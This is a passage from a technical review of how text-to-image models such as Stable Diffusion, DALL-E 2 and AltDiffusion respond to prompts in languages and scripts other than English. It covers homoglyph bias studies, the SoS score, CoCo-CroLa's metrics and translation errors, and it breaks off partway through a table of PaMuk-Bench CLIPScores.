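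Stray captions can also teach CLIP to link a language with the look of certain pictures, which stray sentences can't teach a language model, because CLIP has to match each caption to its own picture within a batch. Tran and Rossetto list an OpenCLIP ViT-H model, the type of encoder in Stable Diffusion 2, whose full name indicates batches of about 79,000 pairs. Suppose one caption in 10,000 is in Hebrew, or about eight per batch, and pictures with Hebrew captions tend to look Israeli. An encoder that only recognises Hebrew letters can then narrow the choice from 79,000 pictures to about eight. Knowing the Hebrew word for "dog" would narrow it from eight to one.

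Hebrew letters are also much easier to learn than Hebrew words, because every Hebrew caption contains the letters but few contain a given word, such as the one for "dog". An encoder with little Hebrew in its training data would therefore learn what kinds of images usually accompany Hebrew captions long before it learned individual words. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for the Israeli-looking scenery that Stable Diffusion 2 draws for Hebrew prompts.

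### What a single foreign letter does

Even one character in a prompt can give an image the look associated with that character's script. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) experimented with homoglyphs, which are characters from different scripts that look alike. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look the same, but each has its own Unicode number and therefore its own bytes.

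When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was replaced with the Greek A, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. When the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" was replaced with a similar character from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script, the women's faces, clothes and jewellery changed to match stereotypes of that culture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved similarly, though sometimes less clearly.

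A foreign letter can also make a word unrecognisable. With a Cyrillic B in "Big Ben in the rain", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places but no Big Ben. A prompt entirely in a foreign script would have both effects, since every word is hard to recognise and every letter indicates the script.

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They found that CLIP's vectors for single characters group by script. When they subtracted the vector for a Latin letter from the vector for a Korean one and added the difference to the encoded English prompt "A man sitting at a table", the picture took on a Korean look, although the prompt contained no Korean. They also retrained only the text encoder, for 500 steps, to treat five look-alike characters as their Latin counterparts. This removed nearly all of the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hardly changed image quality. The denoising network must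 still have learned to turn a "Korean" vector into a Korean-looking picture, but the encoder produces that vector.

One study compared CLIP with a multilingual version trained on about a hundred languages. For five scripts, it measured how much more closely each model associated the characters with words for their own region than with Western ones. The effect in CLIP was between 1.07 and 1.86 standard deviations and statistically significant for every script. In the multilingual version, it was between -0.46 and 0.40 and never significant.

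The effect weakens in long, detailed prompts. It was generally smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the Korean character had a stronger effect than before. The effect also depends on the model's training data. The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese but Stable Diffusion's look African.

Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, added meaningless strings of letters to English prompts, such as "a photo of food йкуаскымдо". They also used a program to search for the letters that would give Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures the strongest national look. An automatic test assigned the pictures to the right culture every time for Chinese and Hindi, matching the result of naming the nationality in English, and did so 83 percent of the time for Arabic, 67 percent for Hebrew and 50 percent for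 Russian. The test covered only six concepts, and the results may be too favourable because the program chose the letters using the same kind of CLIP comparison that later graded the pictures.

Ventura and colleagues also found that the models drew fewer concepts correctly when prompts contained more non-English text. With more of this text, the models receive a stronger signal of which language the prompt is in but less of its meaning.

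### Measuring language against meaning

In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) measured this trade-off on a much larger scale. SoS stands for "Surface-over-Semantics", where the surface is a prompt's language and script and the semantics is its meaning. Each prompt names a person from one of 171 cultural identities, for example "A photo of a German woman". Combining the identities with three person words and three ways of phrasing the request gives 1,539 prompts. Native speakers translated these from English into 13 other languages, and seven image generators each drew one picture for every version, about 150,000 pictures in total.

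Consider a Finnish prompt for a German person. If the model follows the meaning, the picture should resemble other pictures of Germans. If it follows the language, the picture should resemble other pictures from Finnish prompts. Holtermann and colleagues average the image encoder's vectors for all pictures of the identity $c$ to get $\text{sem}_c$, and its vectors for all pictures from prompts in the language $l$ to get $\text{sur}_l$. For a picture with vector $e$, the score is

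$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{sem}_c, e) - \cos(\text{sur}_l, e)$$

If the picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the average German picture and 0.75 to the average picture from Finnish prompts, its score is 0.70 - 0.75 = -0.05. A negative score means the picture is closer to the language, and a positive score means it is closer to the meaning.

Unlike CLIPScore, the SoS score doesn't compare pictures with text, so CLIP's poor grasp of other languages can't distort it directly. To check the score, three people from China, Germany and India assigned each of 450 of the pictures to one of five cultures, including the one in the prompt and one that matched the prompt's language. CLIPScore classified each picture by comparing it with an English caption for each of those two cultures.

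| Measured against the human choices | SoS score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all languages | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy without English prompts | 79.1% | 76.3% |
| Share of "follows the language" verdicts that were right | 94.8% | 86.8% |

The SoS score was right only 51 percent of the time on English prompts. Holtermann and colleagues think this is because pictures from English prompts vary so much that their average means little. When English prompts are excluded, the SoS score is ahead by 2.8 percentage points, or about ten pictures. Its clearer advantage is that when it indicated that a picture followed the language, people nearly always agreed. The human choices are themselves uncertain, since the three people agreed only moderately with each other (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

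Other checks support the score. The pattern was similar with DINO, an image encoder trained without text, so CLIP's English captions aren't the cause. Holtermann and colleagues also repeated part of the study in seven languages with houses instead of people, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.876. The house prompts still named a nationality, as in "a house a German person lives in", so this check doesn't cover plain words such as "dog".

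### Which models follow the language

Six of the seven models had a negative average. These are four of the averages:

| Model | Average SoS score |
|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | -0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | -0.043 |
| SDXL | -0.048 |

AltDiffusion, the exception, has a text encoder trained for nine languages. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' 2024 model FLUX.1-dev also had negative averages. Differences between models are more informative than the sign of a small score, because a picture's similarity to an average depends partly on how varied the averaged pictures are. Kandinsky 3's score of -0.007 is best read as roughly balanced.

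Every model except AltDiffusion showed a strong surface tendency in two to six languages. Holtermann and colleagues call the tendency strong when a model's median score for a language falls in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of model and language. About 25 combinations would qualify even if all the models had done well, so the result shows where the problem is concentrated but not how serious it is.

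AltDiffusion's scores fit the idea that unfamiliar languages cause the problem. Its images mostly followed the prompt's meaning, but they depended more on the prompt's language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not in its multilingual training. FLUX had strongly negative scores for Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

To see how these scores relate to the pictures, Holtermann and colleagues had another AI model describe the images and looked for words that were unusually common for one language. Every prompt asked for a person, but Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and one Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures for Finnish prompts. Words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush" appeared in the descriptions of more than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures for Amharic prompts.

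Some associations have no obvious link to a culture. For six languages, including Hindi, Korean and Arabic, the descriptions of Kandinsky 3's pictures often contained words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike". Kandinsky 3 seems to have a general style for text it can't process. The word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of nearly a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures for Chinese prompts.

A model can get a low SoS score even when it draws the concept. If a user asks in Finnish for a German person, an image of a Finnish-looking person and an image of an empty snowy forest could both score low, but only the forest fails to show the concept.

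### Following the signal through the encoder

It's possible to see roughly what the encoder has worked out at each stage by making a picture before it has finished. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, take the vectors $h^l$ that come out of layer $l$, apply the encoder's usual final rescaling (ln) and pass the result to the denoising network:

$$I_l = \text{Diff}(\text{ln}(h^l))$$

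Toker and colleagues used English prompts to generate images from different layers of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, whose encoder is Google's T5. Common animals such as the kangaroo could appear as early as layer 8 of 24, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. When a model failed to draw a rare animal or a famous person, the earlier layers had seldom produced a correct picture either. The researchers conclude that in such cases the encoder mostly lacks the information. The same may be true of the Hebrew word for "dog", though they didn't test other languages.

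Holtermann and colleagues applied the method to every fourth layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 in all 13 non-English languages. SoS scores were only slightly negative in the early layers, apart from Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and generally became more negative in later ones. From layer 20 of Kandinsky 3's encoder, scores for the European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most of the Asian languages became even more negative. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that later layers normally process meaning, and that an encoder trained on too little text in a language relies on surface features instead.

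This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Pictures from early layers are often little more than noise, so the average picture for an identity looks much like the average picture for a language, and the score stays near zero whatever the encoder has recognised. Part of the later increase may come only from the pictures becoming clearer. Scores from different layers are also hard to compare, because each layer has its own averages.

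The split between European and Asian languages in Kandinsky 3 occurs late in the encoder, which makes it harder to explain as a side effect of noise. But nobody varied how much text in a given language the encoder had trained on. Struppek and colleagues provide better evidence for a cause. They changed the encoder's output and then its weights, and saw the pictures change, though they tested single characters rather than whole sentences.

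### Is it the script or the language?

The experiments with single letters show that script alone can change a picture. Holtermann and colleagues provide a way to test whether script also explains differences between whole languages. For each pair of languages, they checked whether the same identities tended to get high or low SoS scores in both.

| Pair of languages | Same script? | Correlation of SoS scores |
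|---|---|---|
| Italian and Spanish | yes | 0.7 |
| English and German | yes | 0.7 |
| Chinese and Korean | no | 0.7 |
| Chinese and Japanese | partly | 0.3 |

The first two rows fit the script explanation, as do the correlations above 0.5 among the other Indo-European languages of Europe that use the Latin alphabet. But these languages also have related vocabularies, come from the same part of the world and are common on the web, so the script may not be the reason. The last two rows fit the explanation poorly. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, yet its scores resemble the Russian ones more than the Chinese ones. Korean has its own alphabet, but its scores closely match the Chinese ones.

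The correlations compare patterns of scores, so two languages can have similar patterns even when their pictures look quite different. Conversely, Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts form one group of similar images, although Chinese and Japanese scores correlate weakly across all models.

Finnish is the clearest evidence that script alone doesn't explain the effect. It uses the Latin alphabet, but Finnish prompts still produced snowy forests, and the prompt language strongly affected FLUX's images. The encoder must be responding to Finnish words, letter combinations or the letters ä and ö. Recognising a language this way is much easier than understanding it, just as many people can identify Finnish on a sign without being able to read it.

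### When the signal of the language disappears

Encoders trained on many languages can have the opposite problem. Ventura and colleagues found that AltDiffusion's pictures reflected the culture of the prompt's language less than Stable Diffusion's did. Whenever an automatic test assigned the wrong culture to a picture AltDiffusion made from a translated prompt, it chose American or German. They attribute this to multilingual training, which they say brings words with the same meaning closer together across languages and so preserves less information about the language.

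*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in AltDiffusion and another multilingual model, PEA-Diffusion. When asked for "a traditional building" in Portuguese or Turkish, the models tended to draw one with no particular local character. Both did better when the prompt named the culture, but an automatic test with 15 cultures still identified the right one in only 44 percent of AltDiffusion's pictures and 36 percent of PEA-Diffusion's.

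In PEA-Diffusion, Shi and colleagues traced the cultural information to a small number of features in one layer of the text encoder. Switching off those features reduced the 36 percent to 8 percent, while switching off the same number of random features reduced it only to 33 percent. They conclude that the model has learned what the cultures look like but uses that information only when prompted to.

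Whether a picture should reflect the language of the prompt depends on the request. Holtermann and colleagues give the example of "house of the president", where someone writing in Korean may well expect a Korean building, but a medieval knight should look the same in any language.

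## How CoCo-CroLa measures concept coverage, and where it errs

Saxon and Wang's CoCo-CroLa measures whether a model draws the right kind of thing, not how well the picture suits a culture. Its accuracy depends on its translations and automatic scoring, both of which have known faults.

### The word list and the pictures

Saxon and Wang wanted a test that other people could extend to new languages without experienced translators, so they built the word list automatically. They took the 2,000 most frequent words from Wiktionary's frequency lists for English television captions and contemporary novels. They then added the category names from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Those names include "beaver" and "raccoon", which a frequency list would probably miss.

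Four online services (Google Translate, Bing Translate, Baidu Translate and iTranslate) then translated each word into Spanish, German, simplified Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian. If one service lacked a language, the program used another service's translation, preferring a service that agreed with the first in the languages they shared. A word that still had no translation in one of the six languages was excluded.

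The program then checked the remaining words against BabelNet, a large database that links words with the same meaning across languages. Some of its links come from Wikipedia, where people mark articles in different languages as equivalent, so this step adds a little human checking. The program kept a concept only if BabelNet listed the English word as a noun and linked it to all the translations. About 250 concepts passed, and Saxon and Wang cut these to 193 by removing words such as "hike", which can be a noun or a verb.

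Most of the list is everyday vocabulary, such as "eye", "pizza", "airplane" and "moon". Some entries nearly repeat each other ("mother", "mom" and "mama", or "bike" and "bicycle"), so the test covers somewhat fewer than 193 different concepts. A few entries, such as "history", "love" and "tall", do not name physical objects.

Each word goes into a translated version of the prompt "a photograph of ...", which fixes the style of the picture without hinting at its content. The program doesn't adjust the grammar, so the English prompt for a dog is "a photograph of dog". Each model makes ten pictures per concept in each language, 13,510 in all. A version of CLIP called ViT-B/32 turns every picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and the scores come from comparing these vectors.

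### Four scores

For a given concept and test language, let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ pictures a model made from the word in that language, and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the vectors of the pictures it made from the English word.

Cross-consistency is the main measure of correctness. It is the average similarity between the pictures from the two languages:

$$\text{Xc} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(v_i, e_j)$$

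With ten pictures on each side, this averages 100 comparisons. The source language is English for eight of the nine models and Chinese for CogView 2, which was trained on Chinese.

Xc can't show whether the English pictures are correct, because it takes them as the standard. Saxon and Wang therefore added a second measure of correctness, Wc, which compares each picture with the vector $t$ that CLIP's text encoder gives the English word:

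$$\text{Wc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(t, v_i)$$

Wc is close to CLIPScore, but without the factor of 2.5. The published figures are cosines multiplied by 100, so 0.27 appears as 27.

Self-consistency measures how much the pictures for one word resemble each other:

$$\text{Sc} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The sum leaves out each picture's comparison with itself, which would always be 1.

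Inverse distinctiveness compares the pictures with $m$ pictures $o_1, \dots, o_m$ that the model made for other words in the same language:

$$\text{Dt} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_i, o_j)$$

A high Dt is bad, since it means that the model draws much the same thing whatever the word.

### An example with two pictures per language

Suppose a model draws two pictures from the word for "dog" in each of three languages. Both English pictures show a dog. One Spanish picture shows a dog and the other shows an empty street, while both Hebrew pictures show a hillside. The table gives made-up scores for how similar these pictures are to the English ones.

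| Picture | English dog 1 | English dog 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish 1 (a dog) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Spanish 2 (a street) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hebrew 1 (a hillside) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hebrew 2 (a hillside) | 0.32 | 0.28 |

For Spanish, Xc is (0.80 + 0.76 + 0.42 + 0.38) / 4, or 0.59. For Hebrew, it is 0.32. To get the other scores, suppose that the two English pictures of dogs have a similarity of 0.80, the two Spanish pictures 0.40, and the two pictures of hillsides 0.90, and that the Hebrew word for "airplane" produces more hillsides.

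| Score | English | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xc (similarity to the English pictures) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Wc (similarity to the English word, times 100) | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| Sc (similarity to each other) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Dt (similarity to pictures for other words) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Hebrew has the highest self-consistency (Sc), so it would look like the best of the three languages on this score alone. But its high Dt shows that the model draws hillsides for everything. Xc is much higher for the Spanish pictures than for the Hebrew ones, although only half of the Spanish ones show a dog. Concept possession means drawing the thing reliably, but Xc is an average, so a model that always draws something roughly doglike can score the same as one that draws a dog half the time. A low Sc is a sign of the second case.

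### Why unrelated pictures don't score zero

The hillsides in the example score 0.32, even though a hillside has nothing to do with a dog. Real CLIP vectors behave the same way. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP's image encoder to compare every pair among 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The average cosine was 0.47, and the lowest was 0.05.

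The reason is that all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the same version of CLIP that CoCo-CroLa uses and found that its image vectors form a shell whose centre is far from zero. Each vector is the sum of a part that all pictures share and a part that belongs to the picture. The shared part is 0.94 times as long as the typical individual part. If the individual parts of two pictures have nothing in common, only the shared part contributes to their cosine, which is then about

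$$\frac{0.94^2}{0.94^2 + 1} = 0.47$$

This matches the average that Liang and colleagues measured.

The value for unrelated pictures varies, however. Some language averages in CoCo-CroLa are as low as 0.24, well below the 0.47 for COCO photographs. One likely reason is that COCO's scenes resemble each other more than a generated dog resembles a generated hillside. Levi and Gilboa found that pictures of common scenes lie closer to the centre of the shell than pictures of unusual scenes do, and so are more similar to everything else.

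Xc has a variable ceiling too. If every vector has length 1, the average over all pairs equals the product of the two average vectors:

$$\text{Xc} = \bar{v} \cdot \bar{e}$$

Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged, so a varied set of pictures has a shorter average vector than a uniform set. A model that draws ten very different dogs will have a lower Xc than one that draws the same dog ten times, even if every picture is right. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 both have a Wc of 27 for English prompts, which suggests that they draw English words about equally well, but DALL-E 2 has an English Xc of 0.61 and Stable Diffusion 2 has 0.76. Levi and Gilboa found that unCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, makes more varied and detailed pictures than an earlier generator, Glide, so variety may explain part of the difference in Xc.

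An Xc of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the pictures are correct, and a ratio of two scores means little. In the example, Hebrew's score is 36 percent of the English score, but none of its pictures are correct. The same drop in Xc can be more serious in DALL-E 2 than in Stable Diffusion 2, because the floor and ceiling of DALL-E 2's scores are closer together.

Wc has an even narrower range. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures and texts in completely separate regions, so the cosine is low even between a picture and its own caption. Across Saxon and Wang's nine models and seven languages, average Wc ranges from 17 to 28, so a few points can separate a correct picture from a wrong one.

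### Two checks on the method

Saxon and Wang tested whether the wording of the prompt affects the scores. They chose "dog", "sea", "airplane" and "ship", whose Xc scores differ widely, and tried many phrasings in English, Spanish and Chinese. The English versions varied the article and used "photograph", "image", "photo" or "picture". The Chinese versions added or dropped the particle 的 and the phrase 一张 ("one", for flat objects such as photographs). They also generated the pictures for all 193 concepts again in the three languages with Stable Diffusion 2 and AltDiffusion.

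The prompt's wording had a limited effect, according to the paper, which gives the figures only in an online demo. This suggests that small grammatical slips such as "a photograph of dog" don't matter much. But the check didn't include Japanese or Hebrew, the language with the worst results. The words around the noun make up most of the prompt, so they could matter more in a language that the model hardly knows.

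Saxon and Wang also checked whether scores on bare nouns predict success on richer prompts. They wrote two prompts, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", translated them into Spanish and Japanese, and gave them to DALL-E Mega, AltDiffusion and Stable Diffusion. They counted a concept as missing if its Xc was below 0.5 and its Wc was below 25. Whenever a model lacked one of the concepts in a prompt, it failed to draw the scene.

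Two prompts, three models and three languages make at most 18 combinations, and many of them are uninformative because the models know the words. For example, all three models could draw snow from the English and Spanish words, but only Stable Diffusion 2 could draw it from the Japanese word. Saxon and Wang chose the concepts because the models differed on them, and they don't explain how they arrived at 0.5 and 25. The result supports the claim that a model can't draw a burning dog if it can't draw a dog, but it doesn't establish that 0.5 is the right cut-off for the other concepts, or for models whose pictures are more varied.

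Saxon and Wang acknowledge that a model that can draw individual concepts may still fail to draw a scene that combines them. It may be able to draw a bird, a keyboard and snow separately but not together, or it may be unable to depict "using".

Neither check compares the scores with people's judgements of the pictures. Holtermann and colleagues had people label pictures to test their SoS score, but nobody has published a similar test of how often the pictures show a recognisable dog when Xc is above 0.5.

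### Rock music and spreadsheets

If the translation is wrong, a model can draw exactly what the prompt describes and still get a low score. In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) rechecked the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese words. Saxon speaks Spanish and Japanese as second languages, and Luo is a native Chinese speaker who has worked as a translator from Japanese. Each read the lists and marked every word that looked wrong, then checked those words in dictionaries and, where necessary, with native speakers.

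They marked 4.7 percent of the words in Spanish, 8.8 percent in Chinese and 12.9 percent in Japanese. Their published list contains 9 Spanish, 17 Chinese and 24 Japanese words, though 24 would be 12.4 percent. These figures are upper limits because the list includes every word that either of them would have preferred to change.

Some of the errors are severe:

- The Japanese word for "rock" was ロック, which mainly means rock music.
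- The Japanese word for "ground" was a term for electrical grounding.
- The Chinese word for "table" meant a chart or spreadsheet.
- The Chinese word for "suit" was a verb meaning "to be suitable".
- The Spanish word for "kid" was "cabrito", a young goat.

Others are matters of taste. The Chinese word for "father" was the equivalent of "daddy", and the one for "bottle" was slightly literary.

Most of the severe errors arose because the services translated single words without context, so nothing indicated which meaning of "rock" was intended. BabelNet didn't prevent the mistake, because ロック is a correct translation of one sense of "rock". Saxon and colleagues found the same error in the Hebrew list and suspect that shared links in BabelNet caused both. They recommend giving the translation service a whole sentence, such as "watch for falling rocks", and taking the word from the translated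 sentence.

Not all the proposed corrections to the translations are improvements. The Chinese replacement for "men" means "many people", and AltDiffusion's Xc fell by about 0.4. Changing the Spanish word for "bird" from "pájaro" to "ave" lowered the scores of all three Stable Diffusion models by around 0.4. The proposed Japanese word for "field" means a rice paddy, which may be the most natural kind of field for a Japanese speaker but isn't what a model draws from the English word. Saxon and colleagues put only the corrections that made a difference into a revised test, CoCo-CroLa 1.1.

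### When a correction changes the picture

To find out which corrections mattered, Saxon and colleagues had four models draw the marked concepts again, nine pictures each, from both the old and the new word. They then compared two changes. One is the change in the pictures:

$$\Delta\text{Xc} = \text{Xc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Xc}_{\text{old}}$$

The other is the change in the text. A multilingual text encoder turns the English word and both translations into vectors, and the measure is how much closer the new word is to the English one:

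$$\Delta\text{SEM} = \cos(t_{\text{English}}, t_{\text{new}}) - \cos(t_{\text{English}}, t_{\text{old}})$$

ΔSEM is 0.067 for "rock" in Japanese and 0.009 for "father" in Chinese, where both words are acceptable. If this text measure predicts the change in the pictures, test developers can find the harmful mistranslations without generating images.

The prediction works well for AltDiffusion, with its multilingual text encoder. The table shows the correlation between ΔSEM and ΔXc.

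| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Only AltDiffusion's correlations are statistically significant. For the Stable Diffusion models, better Chinese or Japanese words had no consistent effect on the pictures. Individual words show the same pattern:

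| Concept | Old word | New word | Change in Xc, Stable Diffusion 2 | Change in Xc, AltDiffusion (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tent (Spanish) | tienda ("shop" or "tent") | tienda de acampar | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| suit (Chinese) | 适合 ("to be suitable") | 西装 | -0.06 | 0.32 |
| milk (Japanese) | 乳 ("milk" or "breast") | 牛乳 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| rock (Japanese) | ロック ("rock music") | 岩 | -0.03 | 0.10 |
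| sandwich (Spanish) | emparedado | sándwich | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Saxon and colleagues point out that correcting a translation helps only if the model responds differently to the original and corrected words. AltDiffusion recognises both 适合 and 西装, and draws a suit only for 西装. Stable Diffusion 2 recognises neither word, so it draws irrelevant pictures for both.

"Sandwich" is an exception, but it is consistent with the rule. The Spanish word "sándwich" differs from the English by one accent, so an encoder trained on English could well recognise it, whereas "emparedado" is less common and looks nothing like the English word. "Sandwich" also accounts for most of Stable Diffusion 2's correlation in Spanish. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.65 to about 0.20, while AltDiffusion's falls only from 0.90 to about 0.84. The evidence that Stable Diffusion 2 benefits from better Spanish in general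 is therefore weak.

Models can also draw the right thing for isolated words in a language where they usually fail. Stable Diffusion 1.4's score for "watch" in Japanese rose by 0.49 when the word for a wristwatch replaced one that also covers clocks. Its training data may have included Japanese captions from shops that sell watches, but chance may also explain some of the increase, since there were nine pictures per word.

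### Artificial mistakes

Fifty corrections in three languages are a small sample for judging correlations, so Saxon and colleagues created more. For each of the 193 concepts in German, Indonesian and Hebrew, they picked ten wrong words at random from the rest of the list and treated replacing each with the right word as a correction. For "eye" in Indonesian, for example, they might correct "guru" ("teacher") to "mata". This gave 1,930 artificial corrections for each language and model.

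As before, the text measure predicted the change in the pictures best for the models and languages with high average Xc, and poorly where Xc was low. Replacing the Hebrew word for "teacher" with the word for "eye" is as large a correction as anyone could make. If the picture doesn't then become more like an eye, translation quality can't be what limits the model.

Part of this relationship is a result of the arithmetic. If a model's pictures are wrong whether it is given the right word or the wrong one, both scores are near their minimum and their difference is close to zero, whatever ΔSEM is. ΔSEM could also be less accurate in Hebrew than in German, because the encoder that produces it may represent Hebrew less well, which would weaken the correlation too. Neither point changes the practical conclusion that translation errors matter most for good multilingual models.

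### Faults that overstate the gap

Mistranslations make a multilingual model look worse than it is. For example, AltDiffusion got a low score for "suit" in Chinese, although it can draw one. Mistranslations hardly affect the score of a model that doesn't know the language, so the original test also understates how much a multilingual encoder improves on an English one.

Mistranslations matter when someone uses CoCo-CroLa to look up a particular concept, but they can't explain why whole languages fall far behind, because their effect on a language's average is small. The corrections that raised Xc, taken alone, increase the average over all 193 concepts by less than 0.01 for every model and language in the study. The German, Indonesian and Hebrew translations had no such review and may contain more errors. But bad translations would lower Hebrew's average by 0.1 only if a model lost as much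 on each of about 60 words as AltDiffusion did on "suit".

CoCo-CroLa accepts only one translation per concept. Japanese has three ordinary ways of writing "cigarette" (たばこ, タバコ and 煙草), all pronounced the same, and the original test used only 煙草. Replacing it with たばこ raised AltDiffusion's Xc by about 0.07. Spanish has "maestro" for a male teacher and "maestra" for a female one, and a test that uses only one of them can't show whether a model draws teachers correctly from both. If a model handles only one form of a word, the test counts the whole concept as missing when it uses the other form, and overlooks the model's failure on the other form when it uses the one that works.

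Using the English pictures as the standard penalises correct pictures that look different from them. If a model draws a tiled Japanese house from the Japanese word and an American suburban house from the English one, both are houses, but they score as less similar than two suburban houses would. Saxon and Wang point out that "face" and "person" don't have the same typical picture everywhere, which caps the scores any such test can produce. The problem is worse if the English pictures are poor. DALL-E 2 drew portraits, toys and dogs for "prince" in English, so even a perfect set of princes from a Spanish prompt would get a low Xc.

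The formula for Xc also slightly inflates English scores. When English is compared with itself, the same ten pictures are on both sides, so ten of the 100 comparisons match a picture with itself and score 1. This would raise a true average of 0.73 to 0.76. The effect is larger in the two-picture example, where English has an Xc of 0.90 but an Sc of 0.80. Comparing Xc in other languages with Sc in English would avoid this.

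### Faults that hide the gap

The Japanese word list translated "bike" as バイク, which means "motorcycle". AltDiffusion drew motorcycles for this word and bicycles when Saxon and colleagues supplied the correct one, but Xc rose by only about 0.02. CLIP's image vectors for the two are so similar that the test counted the motorcycles as correct. The same could happen whenever a model draws something that resembles the right object, such as a wolf for a dog or a van for a truck. This would inflate scores most for languages a model has partly learned, since its errors in those languages are more likely to resemble the right object than to be unrelated images such as hillsides.

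Nouns that don't name anything visible also narrow the average gap. "History" has no typical picture, so a model's English pictures of it vary and Xc is low in every language, including English. A fixed threshold would count such a word as missing everywhere, which wouldn't show any difference between languages. Saxon and colleagues removed words such as "history" and "jump" from version 1.1.

The way Saxon and Wang chose the words probably hides more gaps in coverage. Each concept had to be either common in English or a CIFAR-100 category, and BabelNet had to confirm a translation in all six other languages. Common words are the most likely to appear in stray non-English captions, so models probably cover rarer words less well than the test suggests. The list also leaves out things that have a name in Hebrew or Indonesian but no everyday English word.

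The effect of CLIP's own training is harder to assess. Xc compares pictures only with pictures, and Wc uses the English word, so CLIP never processes Hebrew text. But its image encoder learned what matters in a picture from mostly English captions, as Saxon and Wang acknowledge. It may be worse at recognising things in forms that English captions seldom describe, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Holtermann and colleagues found that, for every non-European language they tested, CLIPScore with English captions matched people's choices less well than the researchers' own SoS score did.

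Evidence from a later test suggests the opposite. *NeoBabel* (2025) introduces an image generator trained on six languages and uses a score of the same form as Xc to measure its consistency, again with English pictures as the reference. It reports the score with two image encoders, EVA-CLIP, which is a relative of CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions.

| Model | EVA-CLIP | DINOv2 |
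|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro (7 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| BLIP3-o (8 billion) | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| NeoBabel (2 billion) | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The order is the same in both columns, but NeoBabel's lead over BLIP3-o grows from 0.02 to 0.16. A separate test of how well pictures follow long prompts suggests that the two models differ considerably. BLIP3-o's score on that test drops from 0.80 in English to 0.50 in Hindi, while NeoBabel's drops from 0.75 to 0.63. EVA-CLIP shows almost none of this difference.

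However, DINOv2 responds more to layout and visual detail, according to *NeoBabel*, so two correct pictures of a dog in different positions can get a low score. Researchers still have no agreed measure for generated pictures, so Gheorghe and colleagues report four. Saxon and Wang suggested recalculating Xc with an encoder unrelated to CLIP, or with classifiers trained to recognise each concept, such as a bicycle classifier, which would have rejected the motorcycles.

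## Which languages lose the most

PaMuk-Bench, from November 2026, is the newest test that gives image generators the same prompts in several languages. French and Italian prompts lose the least accuracy compared with English, and Danish and Romanian prompts lose considerably more. Arabic and Hindi prompts produce pictures almost unrelated to the text. Older tests found similar losses in other languages, and they help show whether the cause is the script, the distance from English or a lack of training data.

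### PaMuk-Bench

Gheorghe and colleagues took 10,000 of their English prompts from COCO captions, such as "Three baby sheep are in a pen with hay", and the other 200 from DrawBench, a test set for image generators that includes deliberate spelling mistakes. People fluent in the target language checked or rewrote 49,505 of the 61,200 translations. For the rest, three programs each translated the prompt once from English and once from Romanian, and the researchers accepted a translation if at least three of the six drafts were identical.

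Each model then generated one picture for each of the 2,080 prompts in the test portion. CLIP compared every picture with the English caption, even when the prompt was in another language, so CLIP's weakness in Hindi could not directly lower the Hindi scores. The table shows the zero-shot CLIPScores, which are cosine similarities multiplied by 100. PixArt-Sigma is an open model from 2024 whose only text encoder is T5.

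| Language | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PixArt-Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.07 | 27.06 | 26.25 |
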